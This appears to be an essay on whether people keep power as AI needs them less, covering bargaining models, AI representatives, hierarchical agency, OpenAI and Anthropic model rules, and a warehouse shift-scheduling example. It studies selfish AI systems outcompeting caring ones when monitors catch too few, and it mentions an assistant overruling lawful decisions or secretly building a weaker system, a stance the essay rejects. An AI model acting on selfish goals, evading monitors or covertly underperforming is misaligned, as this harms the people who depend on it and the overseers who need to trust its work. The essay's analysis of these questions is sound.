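The AI has its own goal and can produce a fraction θ (theta) of its full output without human help. If it gives no weight to human welfare, it gains from that help only if it gives people less than a fraction 1 − θ of the resources in return. People need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before. An AI that can produce half its output alone could give them up to half, far more than they need. One that can produce 95% alone would give them at most a twentieth, so no bargain could give them enough.

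Even when the AI needs them completely, people may get a poor deal, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if talks failed. Suppose people would lose 80% of what they had before AI if talks failed, and that they need a twentieth of the resources to keep working. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only that twentieth, and their payoff would be 0.39, compared with the original 0.63.

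Once the AI no longer needs people, they stay as well off as before only if it gives weight to their welfare. Mohseni calculates that this weight must approach 100% as the AI becomes more capable, if more resources would always help it achieve its goals. The weight could be lower if the AI's goals could be fully satisfied.

Mohseni assumes without proving that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, and that people will find it harder to impose costs on it. New kinds of human work might keep appearing instead. An AI that no longer needed people might also have less reason to harm them, as Matthew Barnett has argued. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if AI left them alone, but points out that an AI could outbid them for land and energy without violence. Biological partners have become dispensable before. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from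 free-living bacteria, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

Competition among AI systems could also remove whatever concern for people they start with. Suppose some systems care about people and leave them 10% of their resources, selfish systems keep everything, and systems with more resources spread faster. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30% of their resources, selfish systems lose 15% on average, which is more than the caring systems give up, so selfishness dies out. If monitors catch only a quarter, the average loss is 7.5% and selfishness spreads.

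### When the average hides most people

In Mohseni's model, people can also do well on average while most of them do badly. If an AI can buy the same help from many people, they undercut each other until they get no more than they would have without a deal. A small group that alone controls the supply of computing has no competitors, so it can bargain for more.

In Mohseni's example, this group is 5% of the population, and the AI can produce half its output without people. The 5% stay better off than before AI even if the AI gives no weight to human welfare. The other 95% avoid becoming worse off only if the AI gives their welfare a weight of at least 0.81. The population average stays at its earlier level with a weight of only 0.73, because the 5% raise it. At any weight between 0.73 and 0.81, the average is higher than before AI but 95% of people are worse off.

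The average can hide only a small loss in this model because nobody's payoff can exceed 1. If the 5% get 1 and everyone else gets 0.62, the average is 0.64, just above the old 0.63. If the others fell below about 0.61, the average would fall below 0.63. Income has no such ceiling, so its average can hide a much larger loss. If 100 people earn £100 each, and then five earn £4,000 while the rest earn £50, average income rises to £247.50 although 95 people have lost half of theirs.

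The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the 95% have less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail. If the 95% had the small group's advantages, they would need no goodwill from the AI at this stage. One way to gain such advantages is to bargain together, so that the AI can't play one supplier off against another. People may therefore need strong groups to protect their individual options.

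### An AI representative for each person

Some people hope to solve the problem by giving everyone an AI representative that would advise them, negotiate for them and be loyal only to them. Jan Kulveit supports the idea but doubts it would be enough, because companies and states would have AI representatives too.

He imagines a world in which individuals hold 60% of the power to pursue goals, and companies and states hold 20% each. If only individuals had AI representatives, their share would rise. But it's hard to see why a company that can afford AI would go without it, and it could probably buy a better representative than its customers could. At present, a tenant who takes a large landlord to court faces expensive lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and the tenant may be cleverer than they are. A tenant who relies on a cheap AI system may have no such chance against an expensive one.

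A company's AI systems can also share information and follow one plan, whereas a thousand tenants would each give their representatives different instructions. If the landlord spends $10,000 on negotiation and each tenant can spend $10, the tenants can match the landlord only if their representatives agree whether to press for repairs or lower rent, and the tenants then keep to the agreement. They would need something like a tenants' union, which would limit what each of them could do.

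How much a weaker negotiator loses to a stronger one is an open question. If the losses are small, cheap representatives might protect people quite well. Kulveit concludes that people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful, which again raises the question of what would hold the state to that commitment once it could manage without them.

### A theory of agents made of agents

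Kulveit thinks that questions like these need mathematics that doesn't yet exist. He calls its subject hierarchical agency, meaning agents made up of other agents, such as a company made up of departments or a state made up of citizens. He compares what we know now to what people knew about conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood part of it but had no common principles.

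He wants a theory that describes the whole and its parts in the same terms, so that a result about a firm could also apply to one of its departments. It should let each level have its own beliefs and have goals for the other levels, as when a firm wants loyal employees. He also hopes it could express what it means for a group to treat its members kindly.

Empowerment meets some of these demands, since the same formula can apply to a captain and to his group. But it doesn't show when ten people have become one agent. To help with the problem of groups and members, a theory would also have to distinguish willing from forced obedience, which effective empowerment can't do, and show how much of the group's control each member shares.

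One critic of Kulveit's proposal agreed that researchers need to know when they can treat several agents as one, but wasn't convinced that the hierarchy mattered much. The critic offered a simple test, under which a group acts as one agent if some goal would make the members' combined choice the single best one available. Two players who each toss a coin to decide between heads and tails fail this test. Each may have a good reason to be unpredictable to the other, but whatever result the pair wanted most, they could do at least as well by choosing it directly.

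The test is too broad. Ten strangers walking to ten different shops would pass it if every combination of their choices led to a different result, since someone could have wanted exactly that result. Ten members would also pass whether they were willing or compelled. Another critic preferred to speak of coalitions, because a theory of three fixed layers would be hierarchical but wouldn't apply at every scale.

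### What developers tell their models to do

AI developers have to act before such a theory exists, because employers, governments and private users already use their models. Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules imply a view about whose options matter.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's rules. The rules now follow five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people the work affects. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within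 them, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It explains that if models chose which instructions to obey by asking what was good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everybody. The model therefore works mainly for whoever instructs it, and other people's interests limit what it may do.

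OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to empower developers and users and to prevent serious harm to them or others. The new value refers to people in general, so it may also cover the agency of people who never use the model.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under this constitution, Claude should treat a business that builds on it much like a fairly trusted employer, and follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. A business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should also support people's agency and weigh harm to third parties.

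Seizing power illegitimately has always required the help of many soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, any of whom could refuse. If AI does their work, rulers may no longer need them, and that check could disappear. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as those people might have done, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

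If a government asks for software to find the organisers of peaceful protests so that it can arrest them, Claude should refuse under Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's 2025 rules also excluded persecution and mass surveillance. But the government might instead ask for software to replace 10,000 benefits clerks. That involves no seizure of power and may be lawful, open and popular, yet it removes 10,000 people who could have objected to a cruel order. Both companies' rules are much clearer about a sudden seizure of power than about the slow loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

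Requests from private users raise a similar difficulty. The leader of a religious settlement might ask for help with a rule that makes anyone who leaves forfeit their savings. The members who may want to leave aren't part of the conversation. Both sets of rules give the model reasons to consider them, but neither settles how to weigh the community's survival against a member's option to leave.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of OpenAI's new examples for not teaching a model what to do in hard cases, because several considerations in each example all favour the same answer. A model may also fail to follow clear rules. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revision.

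### A company that wants to set everyone's shifts

Suppose a company with 30 warehouse workers asks an AI assistant to design a scheduling system that raises output and ends workers' choice of shifts. Each worker currently chooses the morning, afternoon or night shift for the coming month. Too many choose mornings, so machines stand idle at night. The warehouse handles 900 pallets a day but could handle 1,000 with ten workers on every shift.

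The assistant could give the company what it asked for and also suggest letting each worker refuse one shift, with the software choosing between the other two. The software could still put ten people on every shift unless more than 20 workers refused the same one.

| Scheduling system | Pallets a day | Each worker's control over his shift, in bits | Total for 30 workers, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
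| Workers choose | 900 | 1.58 | 47.5 |
| Software chooses | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Software chooses, but each worker may refuse one shift | 1,000 | 0.58 | 17.5 |

The figures for the last system are based on the software picking at random between the two remaining shifts. Even 0.58 bits may matter a lot to a father who can't leave his children alone at night, because he can be sure to avoid the night shift. The extra output comes from covering every shift, which can be done without taking away all of the workers' choice.

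The assistant should probably help under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. The request is lawful, and the company making it has an ordinary business reason and can reverse the change. The assistant also has good reason to point out what the workers would lose and to propose giving them the right to refuse, based on what OpenAI calls human agency and care and on Anthropic's concern for third parties.

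The company might reply that it has considered this and still wants full control. Neither set of rules clearly tells the assistant to refuse at that point, and I don't think it should.

An assistant that overruled lawful decisions about shifts would take control from the company without giving any to the workers. It also should not pretend to comply while building a weaker system, because the company then couldn't trust anything else the assistant built.

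The workers may also lose the benefit of a supervisor's discretion, which the table leaves out. A supervisor who used to draw up the schedule could quietly spare someone whose mother was ill. If software applies the schedule and nobody may change it, no one can do that. The assistant could ask the company to name a person who can grant exceptions, which would reduce output very little.

The loss is also larger if other employers do the same. Suppose a town has twenty warehouses, and eight of them let workers choose their shifts. A worker who loses that choice at one warehouse can apply to the other seven. But if all eight ask the same assistant for the same system, each request looks as reasonable as the last, and eventually no warehouse in town offers the choice. An assistant that judges each request separately would miss this. A union that bargained with all twenty warehouses could prevent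 it, and so could a legislature. Oregon already requires large retailers, hotels and restaurants to publish work schedules two weeks in advance.
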